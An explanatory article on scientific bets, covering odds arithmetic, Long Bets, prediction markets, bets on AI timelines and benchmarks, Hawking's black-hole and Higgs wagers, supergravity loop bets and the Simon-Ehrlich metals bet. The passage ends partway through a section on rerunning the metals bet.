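# Bets on AI Timelines and the Tradition of Scientific Wagers

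## What is a scientific bet, and what do its odds mean?

A scientific wager is a bet between named people on a question that observation, experiment, proof or agreed data can settle. The earliest known example dates from 1600, when the astronomer Johannes Kepler bet his rival Christian Longomontanus that he could work out the orbit of Mars in eight days. Kepler needed five years, according to LaFee's *Odds & Ends* (2004). Scientists have since bet on particles, black holes, metal prices and the number of human genes, usually for a small sum, a dinner or a bottle of wine. Since 2021, researchers, economists and writers have made such bets on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance.

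Unlike a published prediction, a bet needs a second person who disagrees, and it carries a penalty for whichever of the two is wrong. *Scientific wagers* (Giles, 2002) reports that Kevin Kelly, a *Wired* editor who co-founded the betting site Long Bets, thought the penalty essential because people who face no penalty for being wrong make irresponsible predictions. The second person can be hard to find. The physicist Jorge Hirsch, who believed he had found a flaw in the standard theory of superconductivity, asked 500 colleagues to bet $100 each against him. He had raised $340 when he spoke to Griffiths for *Physicists who fancy a flutter*.

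Unlike a bet, a prize has no opposing side. In 1684 the architect and astronomer Christopher Wren offered a book worth 40 shillings to anyone who could derive Kepler's laws from the inverse-square law of gravity within a couple of months. Entrants risked only their time, and Wren was not claiming they would fail.

A prediction market is an exchange where many people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson worked out the idea around 1990, and an early version, the Foresight Exchange, used play money. A trader there bought a pair of coupons on a claim, one paying $1 if the claim came true and the other paying $1 if it did not, then kept one and sold the other. Giles reported that in November 2002 the "yes" coupon on the cloning of an adult human by 2005 cost 36 cents, which put the chance at 36%. Prediction markets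 have since attracted large sums of real money. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) counted more than three million accounts on one exchange, Polymarket, and contracts with a face value of about $110 billion between November 2022 and September 2026. Those traders mostly do not know one another, and the price moves with every trade, whereas two people who make a bet agree on one price and keep it.

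### The parts of a bet

A complete bet has a proposition, a deadline, stakes, odds, resolution criteria (written conditions for deciding who won), a judge and a means of payment. Bettors can agree on most of these quickly. The physicist Garrett Lisi, writing for Physics Forums, recalls that after a talk by the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, he asked for a bet on whether anyone would find superparticles, a class of particles that some theories predict. Wilczek proposed stakes of $1,000 and a deadline of six years, and the conference host, Max Tegmark, agreed to arbitrate.

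The proposition of a bet has to be worded carefully. James Peebles, a Princeton cosmologist, told LaFee that betting organises a person's thinking, because the bettor has to work out exactly what the bet is about and which side to take. Tommaso Dorigo, a particle physicist at Padua, bet $1,000 that the Large Hadron Collider would discover no physics beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, by the end of 2010. He named a machine and a date, so he would not have lost the bet if the discovery had come from somewhere else or a year late.

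The deadline can matter as much as the event. Polymarket often lists one question under many dates, and Fan and colleagues give an example from February 21, 2026, one week before the United States struck Iran. A contract on a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents, one on a strike by March 31 cost 63 cents, and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year but unlikely that week. Any bet with a deadline is about both whether and when the event will happen, so a bettor who is right about the event can still lose on the date. Without a deadline, one side may have no way to win. The computer designer Danny Hillis bet the technologist Nathan Myhrvold $2,000 that the universe will eventually stop expanding. Hillis could collect if the expansion stops, but Myhrvold never can, because it could always stop later.

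Stakes are what each party gives up by losing, and most bettors fix them at the start. In 1980, the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich instead agreed that the loser would pay the change in price of $1,000 worth of five metals over ten years. Ehrlich lost and owed Simon $576. In a bet like this, the payment depends on how wrong the loser was, so the usual arithmetic of odds does not apply.

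Resolution criteria can run from a sentence to several pages. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a $20,000 bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 by holding a conversation so well that a questioner cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil needed a separate essay, *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), to explain the rules. Someone must then apply the criteria. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted a flat-Earther's £500 challenge to prove that the Earth curves, and he had an independent referee look through the telescope. On Polymarket, one participant reports the outcome, anyone may dispute the report, and holders of a digital token vote on disputes.

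Payment is the part of a bet that bettors most often leave to trust. The chance that the loser will not or cannot pay is called counterparty risk, and it exists even when the stakes are small. In 2004, Peebles was still waiting for a bottle of scotch he had won in a bet on the age of galaxy clusters. *Long Term Bets* describes some ways to manage this risk. Friends can confirm the bet by email. If more money is at stake or trust is lower, bettors can pay into a joint investment account, but this locks up the money for the whole period and does not rule out cheating. If they have very little trust, they can pay a third party in advance. Two researchers on ageing, Steven Austad and Jay Olshansky, also had to plan for their own deaths, because their bet on whether anyone will live to 150 runs until 2150. Each put $150 into a trust fund and promised that he or his heirs would add $10 a year.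 They expect the fund to reach $500 million, and a panel of scientists is to decide whose descendants receive it.

### The arithmetic of odds

Odds are the ratio of the two stakes. Suppose that Ana bets that an event will happen and stakes *a*, while Ben bets that it will not and stakes *b*. If the event happens Ana gains *b*, and if it does not she loses *a*. When she gives the event a probability *p*, her average gain is

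*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*, which equals *p* × (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

This is zero when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Ben's average gain is then zero too, because he loses whatever Ana wins. This value of *p*, at which neither side gains or loses on average, is the bet's implied probability.

If Ana stakes $100 that an event will happen and Ben stakes $300 that it won't, the odds are 3:1, the pot is $400, and the implied probability is 100/400, or 25%. Ana should accept only if she thinks the probability is higher than 25%, and Ben only if he thinks it is lower. If she believes it is 40% and he believes it is 10%, she expects to gain 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60, and he expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $300 = $60. Both can expect to profit only because they disagree about the probability.

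An onlooker who sees the stakes learns only that Ana's estimate is above 25% and Ben's is below it. The odds fall between their two beliefs and match neither. Ana could have staked anything from about $34 to just under $200 against Ben's $300, and both would still have expected to gain. The odds they agree on depend on bargaining and on what each thinks the other knows. *Bets*, a discussion of how to price a wager, recommends that a bettor facing someone less informed name a price between their own estimate and what they think the other person's is. Against someone better informed, it recommends naming the price the other person seems to believe in. A bettor who follows this advice may offer odds that differ noticeably from their own estimate.

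The same formula turns any quoted odds into a percentage. Even odds imply 50%, and 4:1 implies 20% or 80%, depending on who puts up the larger stake. LaFee reports that the astronomer Arthur Eddington advised against betting on anything in science at more than 10 or 12 to one. Twelve to one implies about 92%, so he was advising against bets that require more confidence than that. In 2004 the British bookmaker Ladbrokes offered 500 to 1 against the discovery of gravitational waves by 2010, an implied probability of 0.2%. Griffiths records that demand pushed the odds down to 10 to 1, or about 9%, within two weeks. The bookmaker had to limit what it might owe, so the odds could have fallen without anyone changing their estimate of how likely the discovery was.

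Reading a probability off a price also requires assuming, as Fan and colleagues point out, that traders care only about average gain and not about risk, and that money paid later is worth as much as money paid now. Even with many traders, prices can be poorly calibrated, meaning that events priced at 62 cents don't happen about 62% of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) tested calibration on 353 million trades and found that prices in political markets were persistently too close to 50%, so a 62-cent contract there meant a chance somewhat above 62%. A bet between two people has no crowd to correct its odds, and the bettors may have motives besides profit. Dorigo, who thought of his bet as a kind of insurance, told Griffiths that he would be happier to lose, since losing would mean new physics.

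### Where people record their bets

For decades, researchers at Bell Laboratories, the American telephone company's research arm, kept a betting book in the tearoom. Physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center started a similar one in the 1980s. Giles found that by 2002 it held about 35 bets on high-energy physics, many of them unresolved. In one, the theorist Michael Peskin won a dinner for four from his colleague Sidney Drell over the existence and mass of the top quark. Such a book records the wording and date of each bet, but payment depends on the bettors' reputations among colleagues they see every day at work.

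Long Bets, which Kelly and the writer Stewart Brand opened to the public in 2002, lets people who may never meet bet against each other. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, runs it and sets out the procedure in *The Rules of Long Bets*. A member pays $50 to publish a prediction under their real name, with an argument for it. The prediction must be about a matter of scientific or social importance and look at least two years ahead. Anyone may challenge it with an argument of their own. Once the two agree on stakes of at least $200 each (in 2002 the minimum was $1,000), both immediately pay the full amount. The money counts as a donation to the foundation, which invests it, keeps half of the growth, and gives the rest to a charity of the winner's choice when the bet ends. Private gambling is illegal in much of the United States, and the foundation took this into account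 when it wrote its agreement with bettors. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive and agree on the result.

Paying in advance nearly eliminates the risk that the loser won't pay. Long Bets also requires even odds and doesn't allow partial wins. The foundation defends this rule as a way to force clear terms, but it shuts out many people who disagree, because someone who thinks an event 60% likely and someone who thinks it 95% likely would both want the same side. It also means that the odds don't reflect how likely people think an event is. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet has implied a 50% chance since 2002, while on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a page where members of a forecasting site pool their estimates, 524 forecasters at one point gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

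Locking up the stakes also limits who will bet. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* calculates how sure of winning a bettor must be for a bet to send more to charity than investing the stake and donating it later. Assuming the stock market returns 7% a year and the fund a guessed 3%, a bettor must be 54% sure for a two-year bet and 73% sure for a ten-year bet. Past 18 years, even certainty is not enough. Because both sides face the same threshold, a ten-year bet makes financial sense only between someone above 73% and someone below 27%. Few pairs disagree that much and are also willing to put up the money. By February 2017, Long Bets had registered 29 bets in fifteen years. Of the roughly $1.04 million then outstanding, $1 million came from the investor Warren Buffett's bet that an index fund would beat hedge funds.

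Most other public bets have no institution behind them. Dorigo made his on his blog, where the physicists Gordon Watts and Jacques Distler accepted it. Most bets on AI have likewise been posted on blogs, forums and the social network X, where readers can see the terms but no third party holds the money.

### Why AI bets are narrower than the arguments behind them

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach some stated level of ability or effect. It is often given as a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software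 engineers than stop using AI to write software. A forecaster who bets at even odds that the event will happen by their median date expects neither to gain nor to lose. Two people with different medians can bet at even odds on a date between them, and each will expect to win.

The larger argument is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. There is no agreed test for it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI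 years ago but still lacks faculties that are essential under other definitions.

A bet needs an observation that both sides will accept, and more observation does not settle a dispute over what a word means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence, so the judge of a bet between them would have had nothing to measure. Two people whose AGI forecasts are ten years apart may likewise expect much the same future but define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that much of the apparent disagreement over timelines comes from different definitions.

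So bettors look for a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for the larger claim, although one may turn out true without the other. Benchmarks are the most readily available proxies, and they appeal to bettors because their scores are public and dated. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standard suite of data, tasks and measures of success. Nobody can try a system on every possible input, so researchers take its score on a sample as evidence of how it would do on the rest. That inference fails if developers have trained the system on the test items. Early benchmarks covered single tasks such as classifying images. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) traces the shift towards testing systems on repairing software, using websites and doing work drawn from real professions.

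Even a bet on a public benchmark score needs to specify how the model will be tested. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Either side could win a bet that some model would reach 90% by the end of 2026, depending on which setup the bettors had specified.

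## What have theoretical physicists bet on, and what did those bets test?

Theoretical physicists, like people who argue about AGI, often disagree about things that nobody can measure directly. They have bet instead on what a telescope would see, what a collider would produce by a given date, or what the result of a long calculation would be. Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge cosmologist and the best-known bettor among them, conceded four bets between 1990 and 2012.

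### Black holes

In the first of these bets, Hawking, who studied black holes, bet against an early candidate for one, Cygnus X-1. A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can leave it. Matter falling towards one heats up and gives off X-rays, which telescopes can detect. Cygnus X-1 is an unseen object in orbit with a star thousands of light years away. Hawking bet Kip Thorne, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), that it does not contain a black hole heavier than the Chandrasekhar limit. This limit, about 1.4 times the mass of the sun, is the most that a white dwarf, one kind of burnt-out star, can weigh. Science Museum Group's *Scientific bet on Cygnus X-1 containing a black hole* gives the document's date as December 10, 1974, although Hawking later said the year was 1975.

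Hawking staked a one-year subscription to *Penthouse*, and Thorne a four-year subscription to the British satirical magazine *Private Eye*. According to the handwritten card, which Vice transcribed, Hawking bet because he had "a large investment in general relativity and black holes" and wanted an insurance policy. He explained in his book *A Brief History of Time* that if black holes did not exist, much of his work would be wasted, but he would have the consolation of winning the bet.

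The two men agreed on the odds. According to Astronomy's *Cygnus X-1*, Hawking wrote that both were 80% certain at the time that the object was a black hole. If a year of either magazine cost the same, the stakes also implied an 80% chance, so neither man could expect to gain.

Hawking and Thorne set no deadline and agreed to settle only when both were 100% sure. In 1988 Hawking estimated that they were 95% sure. Two years later, while Thorne was in Moscow, Hawking and his companions broke into Thorne's office at Caltech with the help of Thorne's students, and Hawking conceded by putting his thumbprint on the card. *Astronomy* attributes the concession to further observations of Cygnus X-1. Hawking later wrote, in a passage reproduced on the web page *bet made by Stephen Hawking and Kip Thorne*, that the case for Cygnus X-1 had not changed much but that other evidence for black holes had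 accumulated. Conceding on that evidence was reasonable if his main doubt had been whether black holes exist at all, but the bet was about Cygnus X-1, and a strict judge of the card's wording could have made Thorne wait.

Hawking, Preskill and Thorne (1991) signed the next bet in Pasadena on September 24. It concerned singularities, points where matter becomes infinitely dense and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, stops producing sensible results. Physicists expect singularities to form inside black holes, where nobody outside can see them. A naked singularity would have no black hole around it, so an observer could in principle see it. The Oxford theorist Roger Penrose had proposed that singularities are always hidden, an idea called cosmic censorship. Hawking took that side and offered £100 against £50, odds that make sense only for someone more than two-thirds sure of winning.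 Thorne and his Caltech colleague John Preskill bet that naked singularities are possible. The loser also owed the winner clothing "to cover the winner's nakedness", embroidered with a concession message.

Their bet was about equations, so it could be settled without finding a naked singularity in space. Hawking claimed that matter following the classical equations of general relativity, which leave out quantum effects, can "never" produce a naked singularity. He excluded any form of matter that could develop a singularity even without gravity, since it would have given his opponents an easy win. But he did not limit how the matter could be arranged at the start, so a single example, however contrived, could beat him.

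Matthew Choptuik of the University of Texas found a naked singularity in a supercomputer simulation of matter collapsing under its own gravity. Below a certain threshold the matter disperses, and above it a black hole forms. Exactly at the threshold, a naked singularity can appear. Browne (1997), in *A Bet on a Cosmic Scale, And a Concession, Sort Of*, reports that Choptuik compared the likelihood of this to that of standing a pencil upright on its sharpened tip.

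On February 5, 1997, Hawking conceded "on a technicality" and presented T-shirts with the slogan "Nature Abhors a Naked Singularity". The same day, Hawking, Preskill and Thorne (1997) signed a new version, in which the clothing must carry a "truly concessionary message" and no money is at stake. More importantly, Hawking now bets only that "generic initial conditions", defined as an open set of initial data, can never produce a naked singularity. This means a naked singularity counts only if it would still form after any sufficiently small change to the starting arrangement. Choptuik's example doesn't count because the slightest change makes the matter disperse or form a black hole.

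Preskill told Hawking that everyone already agreed on one naked singularity, the Big Bang. The new wording avoids this objection because it covers only singularities that develop from earlier conditions. Hawking had lost the first bet but kept his view of nature, because he had signed a stronger claim than he believed. At the end of 2017, less than three months before Hawking died, a commenter on Physics Forums described the second version as still wide open.

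Hawking, Thorne and Preskill (1997) signed a third black hole bet on February 6, the day after the concession, with Thorne now on Hawking's side. In the 1970s Hawking had worked out that black holes slowly give off radiation and eventually evaporate. He argued that the radiation carries no information about what fell in, so that information is lost for good. This contradicts quantum mechanics, under which physical processes can scramble information but never destroy it. In *On Hawking's Concession*, Preskill (2004) illustrates the rule with an encyclopedia. The ashes of volume A and volume B would look much alike, but with good enough technology he could in principle work out from the flames and ashes which one he had burned.

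The bet expresses this in terms of pure quantum states. A pure state describes a system as completely as quantum mechanics allows, while a mixed state leaves out some of the information. Preskill bet that if matter in a pure state collapses into a black hole, whatever is left after the hole evaporates will always be in a pure state too. The losers would give the winner an encyclopedia of his choice, "from which information can be recovered at will".

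No experiment was likely to decide the matter, because a black hole as heavy as the sun would take around 10<sup>67</sup> years to evaporate. Hawking nevertheless conceded at a conference in Dublin on July 21, 2004, because of a new argument he had developed. He argued that a black hole forms only an apparent event horizon, never a true one from which nothing can return, so the information can eventually get out. He gave Preskill a 2,688-page baseball encyclopedia. Overbye (2004), in *About Those Fearsome Black Holes?*, reported that Hawking was abandoning a position he had taken 30 years earlier.

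Preskill accepted the book, but wrote three days later that he did not understand Hawking's argument well enough to summarise it and was not sure he agreed with Hawking's reason for conceding. He gave more weight to the work of string theorists, particularly Juan Maldacena, which he said made a strong but circumstantial case that information survives. Thorne wanted to study Hawking's paper before deciding, and has never formally conceded. In *The Truth Is Still Out There*, Ginsparg (2004) warned newspaper readers that the science was much less settled than the wager.

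The physicist's blog post *The Entropy of Lost Bets* raises the harder problem of what could settle this bet. A quantum theory of gravity in which pure states stay pure would be some evidence, but physicists would still need a reason to think it describes our universe. The three bettors wrote a precise proposition but didn't specify how to find out whether it was true. According to the Science Museum Group's *Bet on the 'Black Hole Information Paradox'*, scientists still debate exactly how the information could be retrieved.

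### Particles at the Large Hadron Collider

Hawking's fourth loss was much simpler. The Higgs boson is the particle associated with the field that gives most other elementary particles their mass, and it was the last piece of the Standard Model that physicists had not detected. In WAMC's *How It Feels To Win A Bet Against Stephen Hawking* (2012), Gordon Kane of the University of Michigan recalls talking with Hawking and several other physicists at a conference in Korea about ten years earlier. Hawking offered to bet that there was no Higgs boson, Kane accepted at once, and they settled on $100. They agreed that the bet should stay open for a long time, since nobody knew when an experiment could decide it.

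On July 4, 2012, researchers at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva announced that they had found what looked like the Higgs, and Hawking conceded the same day. Slate's *Is Stephen Hawking About To Lose Another Bet?* (2012) traces the bet to his idea that tiny black holes would mask the particle. In *Hawking says he lost $100 bet over Higgs discovery* (2012), Hawking himself says he bet against the Higgs because the great advances in physics have come from experiments with unexpected results. Four days after the announcement, Kane was still waiting to hear from Hawking and planned to hang the cheque on his wall.

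Another Higgs bet ended that day. At a dinner in Uppsala Castle in 2005, the theorist Frank Wilczek bet the experimentalist Janet Conrad ten chocolate Nobel coins that the Standard Model's Higgs exists. According to Physics Today (2011), Robert Garisto, an editor of the journal *Physical Review Letters*, was appointed adjudicator. Conrad realised on July 4 that she would have to pay, MIT News reported.

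Physicists would have learned just as much if the LHC had not found the Higgs, because the Standard Model required the particle, or something doing the same job, within a range of energies that the collider could search. Supersymmetry sets no such limit for the particles it predicts. In this theory, each known boson, such as the photon, has a fermion partner, and each known fermion, such as the electron, has a boson partner. These partners, called superparticles, could explain why gravity is so weak and what dark matter is made of. Since no one has seen any, they must be heavier than their known counterparts if they exist. The theory does not predict how much heavier they are, or how much energy a collider would need to make them.

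In July 2000, physicists at a meeting in Copenhagen passed round a sheet for bets on whether the LHC would find supersymmetry within ten years. The losers were to buy the winners liquor. Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate who signed "no", said in Symmetry's *The supersymmetric bet* that supersymmetry would explain things but would itself need explaining. The LHC started late and at reduced energy, so it had barely tested the theory by the original deadline. The "no" side had won under the terms but offered five more years, according to Niels Bohr International Academy's *Supersymmetry bet settled at NBIA workshop* (2016). The group renewed the bet in 2011, with a new deadline of June 16, 2016. New people could join, and anyone who had already bet could change sides, though few did.

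No superparticles appeared. On August 22, 2016, the group met again in Copenhagen, where the host declared that the 20 people who had signed "yes" had lost. Each owed a bottle of "good cognac at a price not less than $100" for the 24 winners to share, according to Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* (2016). The adjudicator, Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had also signed "yes", but the result was so clear that his stake in the outcome did no harm. He handed his own bottle to Poul Damgaard, one of the winners. Hawking, who had not signed, said he would have bet "no".

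Wilczek's $1,000 bet with Garrett Lisi ran over almost the same period. Wilczek's own work gave him a reason for confidence. In 1981 he and two colleagues had calculated how the strengths of three of the fundamental forces change at very small distances. The three strengths nearly become equal at one distance with only the known particles, and they can meet exactly if superparticles are added, as physicists would expect if the three forces were versions of a single one. Lisi replies in *Garrett Lisi's Superparticle Bet With Frank Wilczek* (2015) that other changes would have the same effect, such as eight Higgs fields instead of one.

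Lisi and Wilczek made the bet in July 2009, and the only written record was a tweet by Lisi. He wrote that the bet was on whether superparticles would be "detected" by July 8, 2015. He had meant "discovered", which for particle physicists requires a signal so strong that random noise would produce it only about once in 3.5 million tries. The difference mattered because the LHC had started a run at higher energy three days before the deadline and could already have recorded some superparticles, although nobody would know until months later. Wilczek tweeted that his memory of the terms was "hazy to nonexistent" and that he would accept the arbiter's decision.

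Lisi thought that winning at this point would be a technicality. Wilczek had chosen six years to give the LHC time to run at its design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), but its first run was at only 7 TeV. The two bettors and their arbiter, Max Tegmark, extended the deadline by a year and made discovery the criterion. Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016) reports that Wilczek conceded on August 17, five days before the Copenhagen meeting. He had also bet the Swedish physicist Tord Ekelöf 100 chocolate Nobel coins that superparticles would be found by a deadline in 2019. He admits in Gizmodo's *Nobel-Winning Physicist Worried About 100 Chocolate Coin Wager Over New Particles* that time was quickly running out. No superparticle was found by the deadline, so under those terms he lost again.

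Everyone in these bets knew that "yes" would win only if supersymmetry was true, the superparticles were light enough for the LHC to make, and researchers identified them in the data before the deadline. Suppose a physicist was 80% sure of the theory and thought that, if it was true, there was a 60% chance of a discovery in time. That physicist would have had a 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, chance of winning with "yes", and so should have signed "no" at even odds despite believing in supersymmetry. A discovery would have confirmed the theory, but the lack of one ruled out only the versions with particles that the LHC should have detected by then.

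Several of the losers relied on this difference. David Gross, a Nobel laureate who had lost a separate bet on supersymmetry, said in Copenhagen that he would go on believing in it, although it apparently did not take its simplest or most accessible form. He advised young physicists to ignore their elders and look for something new, but said he was too old to do so himself. Arkani-Hamed compared himself to a schoolboy asking for another week to finish his homework. He pointed out in Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet* that the LHC had gathered only 1% of the data it was due to collect. He said the data had excluded the plainest form of the theory, but he favoured split supersymmetry, in which only half of the Standard Model's particles have partners within reach.

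Both replies are logically sound, since no collider can exclude particles of unlimited mass. But anyone who makes them gives up some of the reasons for expecting superparticles. Lisi notes that superparticles would balance out the enormous energy that theory predicts for empty space only if some of them have masses close to the Higgs's. Each search that finds nothing therefore weakens an argument for supersymmetry without refuting the theory. Hershberger wrote in *The status of supersymmetry* (2021) that the theory was facing a reckoning but that many researchers were not giving up. By January 2026, the LHC had still found nothing beyond the Standard Model (The Quanta Podcast, *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, 2026).

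### Infinities in supergravity

Zvi Bern, a theorist at the University of California, Los Angeles, bets bottles of wine on the results of calculations. He studies gravitons, hypothetical particles that would carry the force of gravity. To predict what happens when gravitons collide, physicists draw diagrams of all the ways the collision could unfold and add up their contributions. The simplest diagrams contain no closed loops, and adding diagrams with one loop, then two, and so on makes the answer more precise. If gravitons follow Einstein's equations, at some number of loops the sum becomes infinite and the theory no longer predicts anything.

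Supergravity adds partner particles whose contributions cancel some of these infinities. N = 8 supergravity, the version with the most symmetry in four dimensions, can't describe the real world as it stands, but if it stayed finite at every number of loops, it might be a starting point for a theory that does. Theorists once expected infinities to appear in it at three loops (Bossard and Stelle, *The Ultraviolet Problem in Supergravity*, 2025). Bern and his collaborators found shortcuts around the standard method, which would involve about 10<sup>30</sup> terms at five loops, and showed that the theory is finite at three and four loops. Kelly Stelle of Imperial College London, who repeatedly bet against Bern, told Quanta Magazine that he had been on the losing side (*Betting on the Future of Quantum Gravity*, 2014).

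Their next bet was on five loops in a fictional world with 4.8 dimensions. If the answer was finite, Stelle owed Bern a bottle of Flint Dry, an English wine served at the wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton. If it was infinite, Bern owed Stelle a bottle from Stags' Leap in California's Napa Valley. Nobody thinks that a world can have 4.8 dimensions. Physicists treat the number of dimensions, *D*, as something they can vary in the equations, to find out how close a theory is to becoming infinite. A standard formula gives the degree of divergence, Δ, for a calculation with *L* loops:

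Δ = (*D* − 2) × *L* + 2.

Seven loops in the real world's four dimensions give 2 × 7 + 2 = 16, and five loops in 4.8 dimensions give the same number, 2.8 × 5 + 2 = 16. Theorists had found symmetries that rule out infinities in four dimensions up to six loops, but none that rules out the infinity at seven. The five-loop calculation was therefore an easier substitute for the seven-loop one.

Bern hoped for cancellations that the known symmetries did not explain. He had noticed a pattern, which 4gravitons' physics blog post *The State of Four Gravitons* (2018) describes. N = 4 super Yang-Mills, a related theory without gravity, first becomes infinite at *L* loops in 4 + 6/*L* dimensions. That number approaches four as *L* grows but never reaches it, so the theory is always finite in four dimensions. N = 8 supergravity had matched this formula up to four loops. At five loops the formula gives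 5.2 dimensions, so supergravity would have been finite in 4.8 if it had kept to the pattern.

It did not. In *Ultraviolet Properties of N = 8 Supergravity at Five Loops* (2018), Bern and his collaborators found that the theory first becomes infinite in 24/5, or 4.8, dimensions. They concluded that at five loops there were no cancellations beyond those the symmetry arguments had predicted. Bern had lost the bet through his own calculation, and 4gravitons expected Stelle to get his wine soon.

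The five-loop calculation decided the bet but left the seven-loop question open. Bossard and Stelle give an example of why five loops might be a misleading proxy for seven. Three loops in six dimensions and four loops in five dimensions both have a Δ of 14, yet the first is infinite and the second is finite, which they call a conundrum. Bern has a separate bet with Gross on seven loops in four dimensions, and the string theorist Michael Green also has a bet that depends on that calculation. The 4gravitons blogger was less optimistic after the five-loop result but would still have bet on a finite answer at seven. In 2025 Bossard and Stelle wrote that nobody knew whether the theory stays finite at every number of loops.

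### Observation, calculation and persuasion

The bet on black hole information was the only one that was decided by persuasion, and it left the most to argue about. Hawking's concession showed that he had changed his mind, but it did not oblige Thorne, who had made the same bet and heard the same argument, to concede too. Nor did it make the argument convincing to Preskill.

Observations settled the bets on Cygnus X-1, the Higgs and superparticles, most clearly when physicists found what they were looking for, as with the Higgs. But bettors can disagree about which observation counts. In 2001 Hawking bet the cosmologist Neil Turok that gravitational waves from the birth of the universe exist. Turok had proposed that the Big Bang was one of a series, in which case there should be no such waves. In March 2014, astronomers using a telescope at the South Pole announced signs of the waves. Physics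 Today's *Hawking claims he wins gravitational-wave bet* (2014) reports that Hawking claimed victory, and that Turok replied that the bet was on results from the Planck satellite, which had not confirmed the signal. A later analysis that included Planck's data found that dust in our own galaxy could account for it.

In 2002 the science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory of the forces of nature. Horgan declared victory in *String Theory Does Not Win a Nobel, and I Win a Bet* after the 2019 prize went to work in cosmology and astronomy. The bet was easy to settle because anyone can check who won a Nobel Prize, but the committee rewards work that others have confirmed, so string theory could be true and still not win one.

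The bets settled by calculation left the least to argue about. Bern and Stelle bet on the result of a specific calculation, so once Bern's team had finished it, no one had to interpret evidence or wait for a better instrument. Choptuik's simulations also decided the first bet on naked singularities. Hawking did not dispute that he had lost, only whether the question had been the right one, and the three men wrote a new bet the same day to address that.

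## Does winning a bet show that the winner's theory was right?

Hawking conceded the first bet on naked singularities but still believed that they do not occur in nature. Paul Ehrlich, who lost the best-known scientific wager outside physics, also thought he had lost on the wrong question. He and Julian Simon bet on the prices of metals, but they disagreed more broadly about whether a growing population would run out of what it needs.

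### The price of five metals

Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, predicted in his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought people respond to shortages in ways that end them. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. According to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?*, Simon expected these responses to leave prices lower in the long run than before the shortage.

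Ehrlich had written that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon replied in the journal *Social Science Quarterly* that he would take that bet. More realistically, he offered to stake $10,000 on his belief that raw materials free of government price controls would not cost more in the long run. He let Ehrlich choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with two other scientists, John Harte and John Holdren, and Simon then reduced the sum to $1,000. The three scientists chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, put $200 on each, and agreed with Simon to compare inflation-adjusted prices in September 1980 and September 1990. The contract would be void if the United States was at war when the bet ended.

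Metals were a strange choice for Ehrlich. Much of his work was about food, as Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) points out. He later wrote that he and his colleagues considered renewable resources a more important sign of the planet's condition, but accepted the bet anyway.

Over the next ten years the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's annual averages. WUTC's *A Bet, Five Metals And The Future Of The Planet* (2014) reports that Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07 in October 1990. The payment implies that the basket lost 57.6% of its value. Human Progress puts the fall at 36%, which would have meant a cheque for $360, but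 Simon wins on either figure.

People who oppose environmental regulation have cited the bet ever since. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, observe that some of them treat it as concrete proof that scarcity is not an important problem. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) listed the bet among his failed predictions.

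### Rerunning the bet

Metal prices also depend on recessions, wars, cartels and speculation, so Simon could have won even if his theory was wrong. Kiel and colleagues reran the bet from every possible starting year between 1900 and 2008, each time buying equal dollar amounts of the five metals and looking up the basket's inflation-adjusted price ten years later. They found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time. The 1980s were among his 15 worst ten-year periods, and his best was 1998 to 2008.

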